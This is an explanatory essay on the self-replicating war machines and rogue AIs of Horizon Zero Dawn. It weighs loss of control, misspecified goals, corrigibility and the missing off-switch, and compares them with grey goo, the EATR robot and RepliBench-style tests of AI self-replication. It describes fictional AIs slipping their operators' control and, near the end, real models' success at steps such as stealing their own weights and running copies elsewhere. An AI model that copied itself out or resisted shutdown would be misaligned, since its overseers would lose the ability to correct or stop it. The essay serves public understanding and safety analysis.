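# Horizon Zero Dawn's self-replicating war machines and the terraforming AI GAIA

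## The game, its story and how it is told

*Horizon Zero Dawn* is an action role-playing game that the Amsterdam studio Guerrilla Games made and Sony Interactive Entertainment published for the PlayStation 4 in February 2017. An expansion, *The Frozen Wilds*, came out that November, a Windows version in 2020, a sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West*, in 2022, and a remaster of the first game in October 2024. The usual sales figure for the first game is over 24 million copies. Sony had counted 32.7 million copies for the whole series by April 2023, including 8.4 million of the sequel, according to PlayStation Blog's *20 Years of Guerrilla* (2023), and Palumbo, in *Horizon Forbidden West Sold Over 8.4 Million Units; Franchise at 32.7 Million*, credited the rest to the first game. But the series total also includes a virtual-reality game, *Horizon Call of the Mountain*, as Gematsu's *Horizon Forbidden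 West sales top 8.4 million units* (2023) notes, so the true number is somewhat lower than 24.3 million. Sony has since put the whole series at over 38 million copies, in a lawsuit covered in TweakTown's *Horizon franchise sells 38 million copies across PlayStation, PC, and Nintendo Switch*.

The player controls Aloy, a young hunter in the western United States of the thirty-first century. People there live in tribes, fight with bows and spears, and share the land with large animal-shaped machines. They know almost nothing about where the machines came from or about the civilisation whose ruins surround them. Aloy learns that machines ended life on Earth about a thousand years before her time and are close to doing it again. It is less clear how much the story is about machines with the wrong goals, and how much it is about people who built no way to stop them, took reckless risks or sabotaged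 each other's work.

### The history in order

In the mid-twenty-first century Faro Automated Solutions, under its founder Ted Faro, sold the Chariot line of combat robots. Its three models (Scarab, Khopesh and Horus) fought together in swarms, built copies of themselves and could turn living matter into fuel. Late in 2064 a swarm belonging to one customer, the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine, stopped responding to commands. According to the fan-written Horizon Wiki, Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist who had once worked for Faro, calculated that the multiplying robots would consume the whole biosphere within 15 months.

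Sobeck saw no way to win, so she proposed letting the catastrophe happen and repairing the damage afterwards. Her secret plan, Project Zero Dawn, was to build an automatic system that would shut the swarm down and then restore life. To gain time, American commanders told the world that Zero Dawn was a superweapon and sent soldiers and civilians to hold off the robots in an operation called Enduring Victory. The system was ready just before the swarm, by then known as the Faro Plague, killed everything.

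GAIA, the AI that governs the Zero Dawn system, needed up to a century to crack the swarm's deactivation codes and broadcast them. GAIA's machines then repaired land, sea and air, and underground facilities grew new humans from frozen embryos. These people were meant to learn from APOLLO, the program that stored human knowledge, but Ted Faro had erased the archive, so they formed tribes that knew nothing of what came before.

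APOLLO was one of nine subordinate functions, specialised programs under GAIA with one task each. On 26 August 3020 a transmission from space, the extinction signal, reached GAIA's main facility and turned them all into independent AIs, by the chronology in Horizon Wiki's *Extinction Signal*. HADES, whose task was to wipe out a failed biosphere so that GAIA could start again, set about wiping out a healthy one, and GAIA blew up its own reactor to prevent it. HADES escaped. So did HEPHAESTUS, which designs and builds the terraforming machines, and which now began to make them attack people, a change the tribes call the Derangement. (Players learn who sent the signal only in the sequel: Nemesis, a creation that had turned on its makers and wanted to deny them a refuge on Earth.)

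GAIA's last order was for one of its facilities to grow a clone of Sobeck, and that clone is Aloy. About twenty years later, HADES had a cult digging and fighting for it, and it tried to use a transmission tower at the city of Meridian to wake the buried Chariot robots. Aloy stopped it with the master override, a device that can purge a subordinate function. Sylens, the wandering scholar who had helped HADES found the cult and later turned against it, secretly trapped what was left of HADES to question it.

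### Evidence from the ruins

Aloy learns this history out of order. She wears a Focus, an earpiece that reads old data, and she and the player piece the past together from datapoints, which are text files, audio recordings and holograms found in the ruins. In the plot summary on PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn* page, Aloy first learns of the swarm in Faro's old headquarters, then hears of Zero Dawn in a military base as a supposed superweapon, and only later, in the project's own facility, finds out that there was never a weapon. For several hours, this order puts the player in the position of the public of 2065, and Aloy believes the cover story as the people who died for it did.

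Six recordings in a ruined base, the Grave-Hoard, give the clearest reason to treat such records with caution. Kotaku Australia has transcribed and compared them. In the first, a Sergeant Guliyev tells his wife he is hopeful, though he mentions that the civilian recruits get almost no training. In the second he is worn out, and remarks that "the swarm's getting better at predicting us". Deeper in the base, Aloy finds the same two messages marked as edited and approved, with the despair removed and the remaining phrases spliced together to sound cheerful. The last two recordings are from his wife. The censors rejected one in which she complains that his mails sound recycled and asks whether he is alive, and approved one in which she is proud and describes the children waving at aircraft.

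If only the approved versions had survived, a careful listener would conclude that the war was going well. The censors also removed the line about prediction, which is the most relevant to what kind of machine the soldiers faced. It suggests that the swarm learned from its opponents, but it is the impression of one exhausted man who could not see the robots' software. Austin (2019) devotes an article, *Lies for the "Greater Good"*, to how governments and corporations in the story justify deceiving the public.

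Other datapoints have other faults. The technical note in Horizon Wiki's *HADES Protocol* is important because it explains how HADES was meant to take command: GAIA withdraws into a protective shell of code, and HADES takes over the controlling position. But the writer admits partway through that some "blues" he has taken are coming on strong and that he is not describing the process very clearly. Horizon Wiki's *The Old Ones (Datapoint)* surveys beliefs about the lost civilisation, but its writer follows the sun religion of the Carja tribe and regards the other tribes' views as primitive. Horizon Wiki's *Elisabet Sobeck Memorial* reports Sobeck's death in the words of her grieving colleagues. Some files are damaged, like the agreement from the sequel in Horizon Wiki's *Zero Dawn Trade Agreement*, which is cut off mid-sentence by a notice of corrupted data.

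GAIA is an interested party too. Much of what anyone knows about the night of the signal, including the reactor and the escape of HADES, comes from a hologram that GAIA recorded to ask Aloy for help, which Gamepressure's *Horizon Zero Dawn* guide lists as "GAIA's Dying Plea". Nothing in the plot suggests that GAIA lied, but this is a single account, and GAIA had every reason to persuade Aloy to act.

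Players cannot finish the main story without viewing Sobeck's memorial, but most datapoints are optional and do not count towards full completion of the game, according to PlayStation's help pages. A player can therefore finish the story knowing the outline of the history but having seen hardly any of the testimony behind it.

Despite their faults, the transcripts of these records are the primary text, along with what characters tell Aloy directly. Summaries by Sony, fan sites and the press are secondary, and they disagree on important points. PlayStation attributes the swarm's disobedience to a "glitch", while Horizon Wiki puts that word in quotation marks and describes a swarm that had become an entity answering only to itself. Digital Trends says the robots had become sentient and "wanted, as any creature would, to replicate and survive". These are three different explanations, ranging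 from a malfunction to machines with desires of their own. The sequence of events also varies between accounts. In The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Horizon Zero Dawn* entry, the cult's war leader, Helis, wakes HADES from dormancy, whereas in the wiki's account HADES sent out a call for help and Sylens picked it up. The wiki's version moves the blame from a fanatic who took HADES for a god to a clever man who bargained for knowledge.

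### What the writers were after

Guerrilla worked out the game's apocalypse late in development. The studio had spent about a decade on *Killzone*, a series of grim military shooters, when it asked its whole staff for new ideas in late 2010. Of the roughly 40 pitches, the game's director, Mathijs de Jonge, thought art director Jan-Bart van Beek's was the riskiest. It described a setting more than a plot, with tribes struggling to survive in a lush landscape dominated by great machines, long after our own civilisation has gone. The green wilderness and robotic dinosaurs were already fixed when John Gonzalez joined as narrative director, he recalls in PlayStation Blog's *Horizon Zero Dawn*. Ben McCaw was lead writer. The studio went through about 20 stories.

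The premise had a gap, which Gonzalez described in Kotaku's *Horizon Zero Dawn's Narrative Director Says They Spent 'Hundreds' Of Hours Rewriting The Story*: "why would humans forget technology if technology was all around them?" The team spent hundreds of hours on the answer before anyone wrote a line of dialogue. A good deal of what looks like a thesis about AI probably began as a solution to this plot problem. The story needed something to destroy the old world, something to build mechanical animals in the new one, and someone to keep the survivors' descendants from learning how the technology worked.

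That is a reason not to treat the game as a forecast, but the failures aren't arbitrary. The writers wanted science fiction grounded in plausible science and realistic extrapolation, so each disaster needed a believable cause. Their main sources, though, were about societies rather than computers: Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and *Collapse*, two popular histories of why some societies flourish and others fall apart. They also drew on Hayao Miyazaki's films *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind* and *Princess Mononoke*. In *Nausicaä*, an army tries to revive a weapon from the war that ended the old civilisation, which is close to what HADES has its cult do.

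Gonzalez told The Ringer (2022) that each datapoint was supposed to shed light on the apocalypse, continue a minor character's story, or satirise the old world. He wanted an "anti-lore game", in which nobody would have to read background for its own sake. In Game Informer's *Afterwords* interview, he called the setting's big mysteries tantalising but impersonal, which is why the writers tied them to Aloy's search for her origins. As a result, the records convey a lot of emotion but little engineering detail. Those about the fault in the swarm's software, for example, show a wife's grief but include only a few lines of diagnosis.

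No statement by the writers specifically about AI risk has turned up in their published interviews. The closest is Gonzalez's remark in Waypoint's *Assembling Aloy*: "This definitely isn't a game that says, 'Technology is bad'." He added that nature in Aloy's world is itself largely technological, and that he found this more hopeful than the bleak picture in the old logs. McCaw came closer to the subject in a podcast announced by PlayStation Blog (2021). The listed topics included whether the team wrote the Faro Plague as something humanity might really face someday or purely as fiction, but the announcement doesn't include his answer.

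### Four terms and three questions

Gonzalez described HADES to Kotaku as a "rogue AI". People also use the phrase for the swarm and HEPHAESTUS, but it groups together several things that can go wrong separately.

Misspecification means giving a machine a goal that differs from what its makers want, so that pursuing it does harm. For example, a satnav set to find the shortest route sends a lorry down a farm track. Loss of control means having no working way to stop or correct a machine, whatever its goal, as with a treadmill whose stop button has broken. Tampering is a deliberate change to a machine's goals or data by someone other than its rightful operators, as when a former lodger who still has the password to the heating turns it off in January. Corrigibility is readiness to let the operators correct the machine or switch it off, a good property that a machine may lack. Cruise control,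 for example, disengages as soon as the driver touches the brake.

The treadmill is doing what its designers intended, and the only problem is that the runner wants to get off. The satnav has a bad goal, but the driver can ignore it, so the only harm is a muddy lorry. Disasters tend to need a combination of these problems. Loss of control can happen because nobody fitted a stop button or because the machine works against the person pressing it, and only the second is a failure of corrigibility. Negligence is a human fault that can lie behind any of these problems, as when someone sets a goal carelessly, leaves out a switch or never changes the password.

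Three questions separate the possibilities in each case: what the machine's makers built it to do, who could stop it, and why they failed to. The first reveals any misspecification. The second shows whether anyone had control to lose, and nobody could stop the swarm of 2064. The answer to the third could be negligence, tampering or resistance by the machine itself.

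## The Chariot swarm, a weapon without an off-switch

Faro Automated Solutions sold the Chariot robots as peacekeepers. Aloy finds three of the company's product holograms in an old bunker. Twinfinite's *FAS Holograms* reproduces lines from their sales pitches, one of which calls the Khopesh a "one-size-fits-all solution to main battle force capability". Customers were buying a force that could win battles and keep going without outside help, but the features that made it independent also made it very hard to stop.

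### Three robots in one unit

A Chariot swarm works a little like an insect colony, with a master unit in charge of the rest. The Scarab, which the tribes call the Corruptor, is the scout and mechanic. It is the fastest of the three models, can scuttle over any terrain, and uses a flexible arm to repair robots and to attack. Horizon Wiki's *Corruptor* explains that it also turns enemy robots against their owners. The Khopesh, which the tribes call the Deathbringer, is larger and slower and carries the heavy guns.

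The Horus is a walking factory. Horizon Wiki's *Horus* likens it to a queen because it builds Scarabs, Khopeshes and more Horuses. According to the wiki, the two smaller robots normally collected organic matter and brought it to the Horus. The game's 3D model of the Horus is 292 metres long including its tentacles, which end in drills for breaking open fortifications.

Armies could destroy a Horus, the swarm's factory machine. Datapoints near the ruins of the Golden Gate Bridge suggest that a warship wrecked one, or at least badly damaged it, by ramming it at full speed. But destroying one didn't stop production, because any surviving Horus could build a replacement, and there were thousands of Horuses by the time the swarm shut down.

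### Four abilities and a missing door

The robots can replicate because their AI understands their own structure, which lets them repair and rebuild themselves and each other from memory. This gives a general an army that can replace its losses at the front. The Horus hologram advertises "fabricating additional units to fill the ranks", which sounds like maintaining a force's size rather than increasing it indefinitely. The designers must have had some rate in mind, because one of the first signs of trouble in 2064 was that the robots were multiplying faster than expected. The records don't establish whether the software contained a hard limit.

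The second ability is biomass conversion, the use of living or dead organic matter as fuel. The robot releases a black cloud, called a "nano-haze", that strips the material layer by layer from up to several metres away and carries it back, all within a few seconds. One datapoint compares the effect on a pod of dolphins to a pink milkshake. Faro's company meant the ability for emergencies, such as an enemy cutting the fuel supply. Horizon Wiki notes that the datapoints conflict on whether the Horus had its own converter. If it had none, the defenders could have starved these factories of fuel by destroying the smaller robots that supplied them.

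The converter may have begun as farm equipment. Game Rant traces it to the Greenhouse, a Faro research site whose public mission was to relieve a food crisis, and where the company adapted a harvesting-robot project for military use. The article also guesses that those harvesters became the Scarab, which the game never confirms.

Third, the swarm can instantly take over enemy machines by seizing their processors, so any robot an opponent sends into battle could end up fighting for the swarm. This only works on automated hardware, not on weapons without processors, such as rifles.

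The last ability is to resist being hacked themselves. An encryption system with the invented name "polyphasic entangled waveforms" protects the robots' software. In a recording quoted by Horizon Wiki, General Herres, the head of the American armed forces, says, "If we had their deactivation codes, we could shut them all down." But a supercomputer would need half a century to crack one set of codes.

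That figure alone doesn't quite justify despair. If the method is to guess keys, the work can be split among computers, so 40 of them could do 50 years' work in 15 months, and a world facing extinction could presumably find 40 supercomputers. The story makes more sense if the swarm used a great many code sets, since breaking one would presumably have stopped only some of the robots while the others went on building. That also fits the plan for Zero Dawn, which allowed up to a century to crack all the codes.

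Finally, the software had no back door, meaning a way to bypass the normal access controls. Ted Faro himself set this design rule. If the ordinary channel for an owner's orders failed, neither the owner nor the manufacturer had another way to command the swarm.

### October 2064

In late 2064 the Hartz-Timor swarm ignored its stand-down codes, attacked its owner's personnel and began to multiply too fast. In Digital Trends' *Horizon story explained*, a single robot fails first and the others follow, but the wiki's account does not include this detail. Push Square puts the failure in 2062 rather than 2064.

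Faro told his programmers to regain control by uploading a software update. They reminded him that the security he had insisted on left them no way to install it. He then asked Sobeck for help. Horizon Wiki uses the game's datapoints to date the next steps. She met him on 31 October. Within 24 hours she had found that the swarm no longer accepted outside commands, that biomass had become its default fuel, and that its numbers were growing exponentially. She based her 15-month forecast on that growth. Two days later she was on her way to brief the American chiefs of staff on Project Zero Dawn.

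The wiki attributes the change of fuel to the swarm's growing numbers, which needed more than the normal supply. Another possible reason is that Hartz-Timor stopped deliveries, since it would hardly have kept supplying fuel to robots that had attacked its staff. The converter was meant for emergencies in which supplies were cut off, so the robots may have switched to consuming whatever they found as the engineers intended. If so, the only fault was the break in command, and the change of fuel followed from it.

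Sobeck's plan horrified the chiefs of staff, who looked for a military alternative. She told them that the swarm would hack any combat robots they sent and add them to its own numbers, and that it was building robots far faster than anyone could destroy them. No one could break into its software before the biosphere was gone. Cutting off its fuel, the usual way to halt a mechanised army, would not work either, because the swarm could use any forest as fuel.

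The swarm's ability to seize other machines threatened most of the world's military strength, because armies had largely replaced people with robots. According to Push Square's chronology, Britain gave up its human forces in 2052 and the United States followed in 2055. Commanders therefore had to send barely trained civilians to fight the swarm.

Each ability made the others harder to counter. Biomass fuelled the replication, and replication replaced whatever the defenders destroyed. Encryption protected both, because nobody could get into the software to switch either off. It also stopped the defenders from capturing Chariot robots the way Chariot robots captured theirs.

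The world would probably have survived if the swarm had lacked any one of three features. Without replication, armies could have worn down a fixed number of robots, though with terrible losses. Without biomass conversion, the swarm would have depended on fuel stores that people could empty or burn. With weaker encryption, Faro's programmers could have hacked their own product. A fourth feature, the ability to seize enemy robots, seems less essential, since a swarm that doubles quickly enough can beat an army without taking any of its machines.

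### How fast is 15 months?

The game gives no growth rate, but a rough calculation can recover one from the forecast. It needs four assumptions:

- The rogue swarm starts with 10,000 tonnes of robots. This figure is invented.
- It ends at 550 billion tonnes, the mass of carbon in all living things on Earth, as Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated it in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018).
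- It doubles at a constant rate.
- It takes 15 months, or about 456 days.

The final mass is 55 million times the starting mass, which takes slightly fewer than 26 doublings, or one every 17 to 18 days. That is slow compared with bacteria, some of which can double in under an hour, but very fast for a force that includes walking factories as long as an ocean liner.

The invented starting mass has little effect on the required doubling time. A swarm ten times smaller would have to double every 16 days, and one ten times larger every 20. Herres's slightly longer deadline, "at best" 16 months, adds about a day to the doubling time.

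Growth like this is easy to underestimate. Six months before the end, the swarm in this example would weigh about a thousandth of its final mass, and nearly all of the world's plants and animals would still be there. The swarm would also be hard to fight. Destroying half of the robots would delay the end by 18 days, and destroying nine-tenths of them would delay it by about two months. The defenders would have to destroy about 4 per cent of the swarm every day just to stop it from growing.

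The sum leaves out a lot. Robots need metal as well as carbon, and the metal has to be mined. They burn much of what they eat instead of turning it into new robots. Once they have stripped a region, only the robots at its edge can feed, so growth should slow down. Oceans and armies also get in the way. On the other hand, the swarm also grew by capturing robots, which it didn't have to build.

A useful check is the wiki's count of thousands of Horuses and millions of smaller robots that later lay buried. If there were 5,000 Horuses of 50,000 tonnes each, roughly the weight of a large liner, and 10 million smaller robots of 10 tonnes each, the swarm would weigh 350 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the figure above. A single Horus would also outweigh the whole 10,000-tonne starting swarm, so 100,000 tonnes is a better starting mass.

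| Starting mass | Final mass | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 550 billion tonnes | 29 | 16 |
| 10,000 tonnes | 550 billion tonnes | 26 | 18 |
| 100,000 tonnes | 550 billion tonnes | 22 | 20 |
| 100,000 tonnes | 350 million tonnes | 12 | 39 |

On the last line, the robots have a more believable five weeks or more for each doubling, but the amount they would have to consume is still hard to believe. To finish off the biosphere in time, every tonne of robot would need about 28 tonnes of carbon a day. Either there were far more robots than the wiki's counts suggest or, more likely, the writers never did this calculation. The forecast works as a story about exponential growth, but the engineering isn't plausible.

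Sobeck's deadline was also surprisingly accurate. Fifteen months from 1 November 2064 is the start of February 2066, and according to the wiki, she died in January 2066, after the projected day of extinction had passed. The end came roughly on schedule, or a little early, despite a world war fought solely to delay it. She may have allowed for the fighting in her estimate, but if she didn't, Enduring Victory delayed extinction by almost no time.

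### The case against a back door

There is a respectable argument for leaving out any emergency access, though the omission looks idiotic in hindsight and Digital Trends mocks Faro for it. If the company's engineers could halt a swarm by radio, so could a spy who stole the method, or an enemy who captured a Scarab and took it apart. The halt would probably come in the middle of a battle. If the access allowed full control and not just a stop, the thief would get a self-replicating army. Buyers also had reason to distrust the manufacturer, because a company that can switch off its customers' weapons can influence their wars.

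Owners of real robots face a milder version of the problem. The security company Recorded Future (2026) lists vulnerabilities in the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and recommends tighter network controls and a plan for carrying on if an owner has to take a whole fleet offline. Both measures are sensible, and they are much easier to combine in a warehouse, where someone can remove a robot's battery by hand.

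Faro had options between a backdoor and no backdoor at all. His engineers could have built a command that only stops the robots, and divided its key among the owner, the manufacturer and a government so that no single thief could use it. An enemy who collected all the parts could halt the swarm but not steer it. The engineers could also have made the robots shut down unless they received a new authorisation every week. That would protect against a break in the chain of command, but an enemy could defeat the swarm by jamming the signal.

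A limit on copying would not have needed a radio signal that an enemy could intercept. A software limit might not have survived the glitch, particularly in robots that rebuild each other from memory, but the designers could have made every new robot require a part that only Faro's factories produced. A rogue swarm would then have run out of parts. However, the robots would also have needed a supply line, and independence from supply lines was much of what customers were paying for.

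All these measures make the weapon somewhat worse, and an off-switch might lose its owner a battle. Without one, the swarm might destroy everyone and everything, but the purchase price would reflect only a small part of that risk. Hartz-Timor therefore had a good commercial reason to prefer a swarm without an off-switch, and the market seems unlikely to have produced the safer design unless a government had insisted on it.

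### Did the swarm have the wrong goal?

The game never explains the "glitch", so we can only diagnose it from what the robots did. It is reasonable to suspect that their goal was misspecified. Suppose the designers gave the swarm the goal of keeping itself at fighting strength and overcoming resistance, and relied on the owner's orders to tell it when to stop. Once those orders lost their effect, nothing would limit the goal, and the robots would go on building, feeding and fighting, using only abilities that Faro's designers had given them. On this view, the goal was bad from the start, but the problem didn't show while the robots obeyed orders.

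The evidence for this neat explanation is thin. No known datapoint sets out the swarm's goal. The unexpectedly fast replication counts somewhat against the explanation, because it suggests that a working limit had failed, which would be a malfunction rather than a badly chosen goal. Bosman and van Wieringen (2023), in *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West*, describe the robots as machines designed to kill as efficiently as possible, which would make extinction the result of doing their intended task too thoroughly. Yet most of the Chariot line's special abilities are for keeping the force going and keeping other people out of its software, and have little to do with killing.

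Tampering has even less support. Nobody in the records alleges sabotage, and the encryption makes an outside attack unlikely, though it wouldn't have stopped an insider at Faro or Hartz-Timor.

It is clear, by contrast, that people lost control of the robots. The robots ignored their stand-down codes, the programmers couldn't install an update, and PlayStation's summary states that there was no override. Long afterwards, GAIA's system finally broadcast the right deactivation codes and the robots shut down, so their shutdown mechanism had apparently worked all along. Strangely, neither the manufacturer nor the owner had a copy of those codes, and the story doesn't explain why.

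This makes it harder to call the swarm simply incorrigible. It disobeyed its owner, but there is no sign that it understood what the codes were for or tried to stop anyone from finding them.

Digital Trends goes well beyond the records when it calls the robots sentient and says they wish to survive. The closest support is the wiki's paraphrase of Sobeck's finding that the swarm had become "an entity in its own right", which describes who was in command, not whether the machines felt or wanted anything. In a Steam discussion, a player who posted after ESOS (2021) called Faro's machines "basically mindless". That seems too dismissive of robots that could coordinate an army and, if Sergeant Guliyev was right, learn to predict their opponents, though a machine can do both without being conscious.

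The swarm's last act is also hard to reconcile with a wish to survive. It consumed its entire food supply and then went into hibernation. A planner that cared about its own future would have left some forest to grow back. Living things can also exhaust their food, as yeast does when it eats all the sugar in a sealed barrel and dies. But yeast doesn't plan, and nothing in the records shows the swarm planning beyond its next battle or meal.

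The lack of an off-switch explains more of the disaster than any flaw in the swarm's goal. A working off-switch would have limited the losses from the same fault to some of Hartz-Timor's staff and an expensive set of robots. Without one, the world would have depended on every swarm Faro sold never developing a serious fault, even if the goal had been better.

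## Real counterparts of the swarm

The fear of machines that multiply by eating living things is much older than the game. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine might contain a full plan of itself and use it to build a duplicate (Nanowerk, *Gray Goo*). Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) traces concern about the safety of such machines at least as far back as a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

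### Grey goo

The best-known version comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book in which K. Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom with molecular machines. If such machines could copy themselves outdoors, artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists named this the grey goo problem. The name refers to how uninteresting the machines might be, even if they could wipe out all life, rather than to their colour or texture. According to Nanowerk, the book gave the idea only two paragraphs and a footnote, and magazines made it widely known.

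Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later tried to work out how fast self-replicating machines could convert the biosphere into copies of themselves. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) starts with the smallest machine that might plausibly do this, made of about 70 million atoms and able to copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing limits their growth, the machines' total mass after a time t is the starting mass multiplied by e^(t/τ), where τ is the copying time. The carbon in the biosphere weighs about 7 × 10³² times as much as one machine. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so converting all the carbon would take about 76 copying times, or just over two hours.

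Most of the paper is about why it would take longer. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need nearly a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but six hours from 10,000. The need for materials is harder to get around, because published designs for nanomachines need much more sulphur than living things contain, and collecting enough could make copying up to 41 times slower.

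The machines could get almost no usable energy from ordinary rock, whereas living matter would supply both carbon and fuel. But machines made of diamond-like material store more chemical energy than the plants they are made from, so the plants might not hold enough energy to turn all their carbon into machines.

The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine gives off about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The faster the machines work, the hotter the planet gets, and at 100°C the biomass they feed on would start to boil. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas considered roughly the threshold for immediate detection, they would have to take about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would be detected sooner.

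The 20 months are oddly close to the 15 months that Sobeck gave the world, but nothing suggests that Guerrilla's writers used the paper.

Freitas also thought that machines able to eat the whole biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, because digesting every kind of living thing is so difficult. In the game, Faro's engineers deliberately built machines that could do this, then lost command of them by accident.

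Drexler eventually concluded that nobody needed to build such things. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, which argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't replicate themselves. They had in mind something like a desktop factory, which could make parts for another factory but couldn't run in the wild, because it would need refined chemicals and outside instructions.

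That argument works well for manufacturing but less well for weapons. A manufacturer has no reason to want a factory that forages, but an army worried about its supply lines might want one, as Faro's customers did.

### The same limits at the size of a Horus

Some of Freitas's limits matter less for large robots. A swarm that doubles every 18 days, the rough estimate for the Faro Plague, takes about 15,000 times longer to double than machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds. Distance hardly limits growth that slow. A robot walking at 5 kilometres an hour would get halfway round the world in under six months, if it could cross the oceans.

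Heat wouldn't stop the swarm either, because robots that run on biomass can't give off more energy than their fuel contains. Living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. If the swarm burned half of that during its last 18 days, it would produce heat at about 4 per cent of the rate at which sunlight warms the Earth. By Freitas's formula, this would raise the temperature by just under 3°C, even if the oceans absorbed none of the heat.

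Materials are a much bigger problem for the Chariot robots than for nanomachines. Freitas's machines consist largely of carbon, which is abundant in living things. A war machine presumably needs a lot of metal. A human body contains about four grams of iron, so a 10-tonne steel robot would need the iron from 2.5 million people. The swarm would have to mine ore or strip cities for scrap, then smelt the metal and make electronics from it while moving.

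Freitas was fairly optimistic about defence, since destroying a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. A defending force can stop replicators from increasing if the ratio of its mass to theirs is at least the time needed to destroy one divided by the time one takes to reproduce. If a defender could destroy a robot of its own weight in a day, and the robots took 18 days to reproduce, the defenders would need about a twentieth of the swarm's mass. In the game, the defenders lose this advantage because the swarm can capture automated defenders and add their mass to its own.

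### A robot that was meant to eat plants

In 2003 Robotic Technology Inc., a small Maryland company, came up with the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded its development. Biodiesel Magazine put the project's value at $850,000, a small sum for a military robot.

*EATR* (Finkelstein, 2010), a set of slides by the company's president, explains the design. Cameras and laser sensors would find vegetation and distinguish it from rocks, metal and glass. A robotic arm would cut the plants and lift them into a shredder, which would feed a furnace. The furnace would boil water for a steam engine, which would charge a battery to keep the robot running between refuellings. The control software came from a US government institute that had spent more than 30 years and $125 million on it. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On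 Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* explains that recognising plants as fuel was still a new task, because earlier self-driving vehicles had treated vegetation as an obstacle.

Finkelstein estimated that a robot the size of a Humvee, a large military truck, could drive 160 kilometres on 68 kilograms of dry vegetation. It would need more than three times that weight if the plants were freshly cut. Gathering 68 kilograms would take about 15 minutes, and a tenth of that would let a parked robot keep watch for ten hours.

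The slides present EATR as a military robot that could "occupy territory and perform missions with sensors or weapons indefinitely", and suggest using it to power swarms of smaller combat robots. They also propose a farm version that would run on crop waste. These proposals recall the game's Horus and Faro's harvesting robots.

But EATR could not reproduce. Running on biomass gives a robot endurance, but the robot would threaten the biosphere only if it could also replicate. A million of these robots, each burning 68 kilograms of dry plants a day, would need about 44,000 years to consume the world's living matter, even if nothing grew back.

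The public worried that the robot would feed on human corpses. On 7 July 2009 Cyclone Power Technologies, which was building the robot's engine, announced that it had finished the first stage of its work. The Los Angeles Times, quoted by Truthdig, attributed this fear to the word "biomass" in the press release, which people took to include corpses on a battlefield. Fox News, Fast Company and CNET repeated the idea, and a typical headline was Discover's *New Robot Would Fuel Itself on Grass, Wood, Human Corpses*.

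Both companies replied that the robot was "strictly vegetarian", in a statement reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Cyclone Power Technologies Responds to Rumors about "Flesh Eating" Military Robot* (2009). They said it would run on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and that desecrating the dead was a war crime. Fox News then ran a corrected story, which The New Republic reprinted in *Best. Correction. Ever*.

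The makers were right that nobody had designed EATR to eat people, but their denial concerned its mission, and its engine could burn more than plants. Finkelstein's slides list chicken fat among the possible fuels, and Scientific American noted that the engineers still had to work out how the robot would tell plants from animals. Restricting it to plants would have depended on the sensors and software working properly.

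The project seems to have faded away, and there is no sign that anyone built the complete machine. Cyclone delivered its biomass power system in early 2010, according to a company statement carried by The Auto Channel (2010). The planned demonstration needed only the feeding and power equipment, not a self-fuelling vehicle. In June 2010 Finkelstein was still looking for partners to pay for a full prototype. Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* later reported that, as far as its writer knew, the plans had been scrapped. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, a web page with a 2025 copyright notice, still describes the robot as moving towards commercialisation, but the notice may only mean that someone maintains the website.

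It is unclear whether EATR inspired the swarm. The corpse story spread online about a year before Guerrilla began looking for new ideas, but the studio's best-known interviews don't mention EATR. Hermen Hulst, then the managing director, told Game Informer that the team had few pop-cultural reference points to use as shortcuts. *Machines (Horizon)* lists insects, arachnids and crustaceans as design influences for the Chariot line. The writers may have seen the headlines, or they may have arrived at the same idea from grey goo or without any particular source.

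### What can copy itself now

Software has been copying itself for decades. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988, spread to thousands of computers without further help. A newer question is whether an AI model can do the same, which would be harder because a model is far larger than a worm and needs expensive hardware.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, 86 tasks based on the steps a model would need to take to replicate itself. The model would have to obtain money and computing power, steal a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on another machine and keep the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. It could rent servers and write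 programs that spread themselves, but it struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so those results are best treated as a minimum. The tests measure whether a model can carry out the steps when told to, and provide little evidence about whether it would try on its own. A copied model also depends on people for chips and electricity.

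Physical machines are much further behind. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a small tower of robotic cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in two and a half minutes if someone handed it more cubes. In 2025 Lipson's group, by then at Columbia University, published work on "robot metabolism", in which motorised magnetic bars join into larger robots that can take bars from other robots. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it go downhill about two-thirds faster. People still had to make every bar, and no robot can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

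### Rules for a weapon that stops listening

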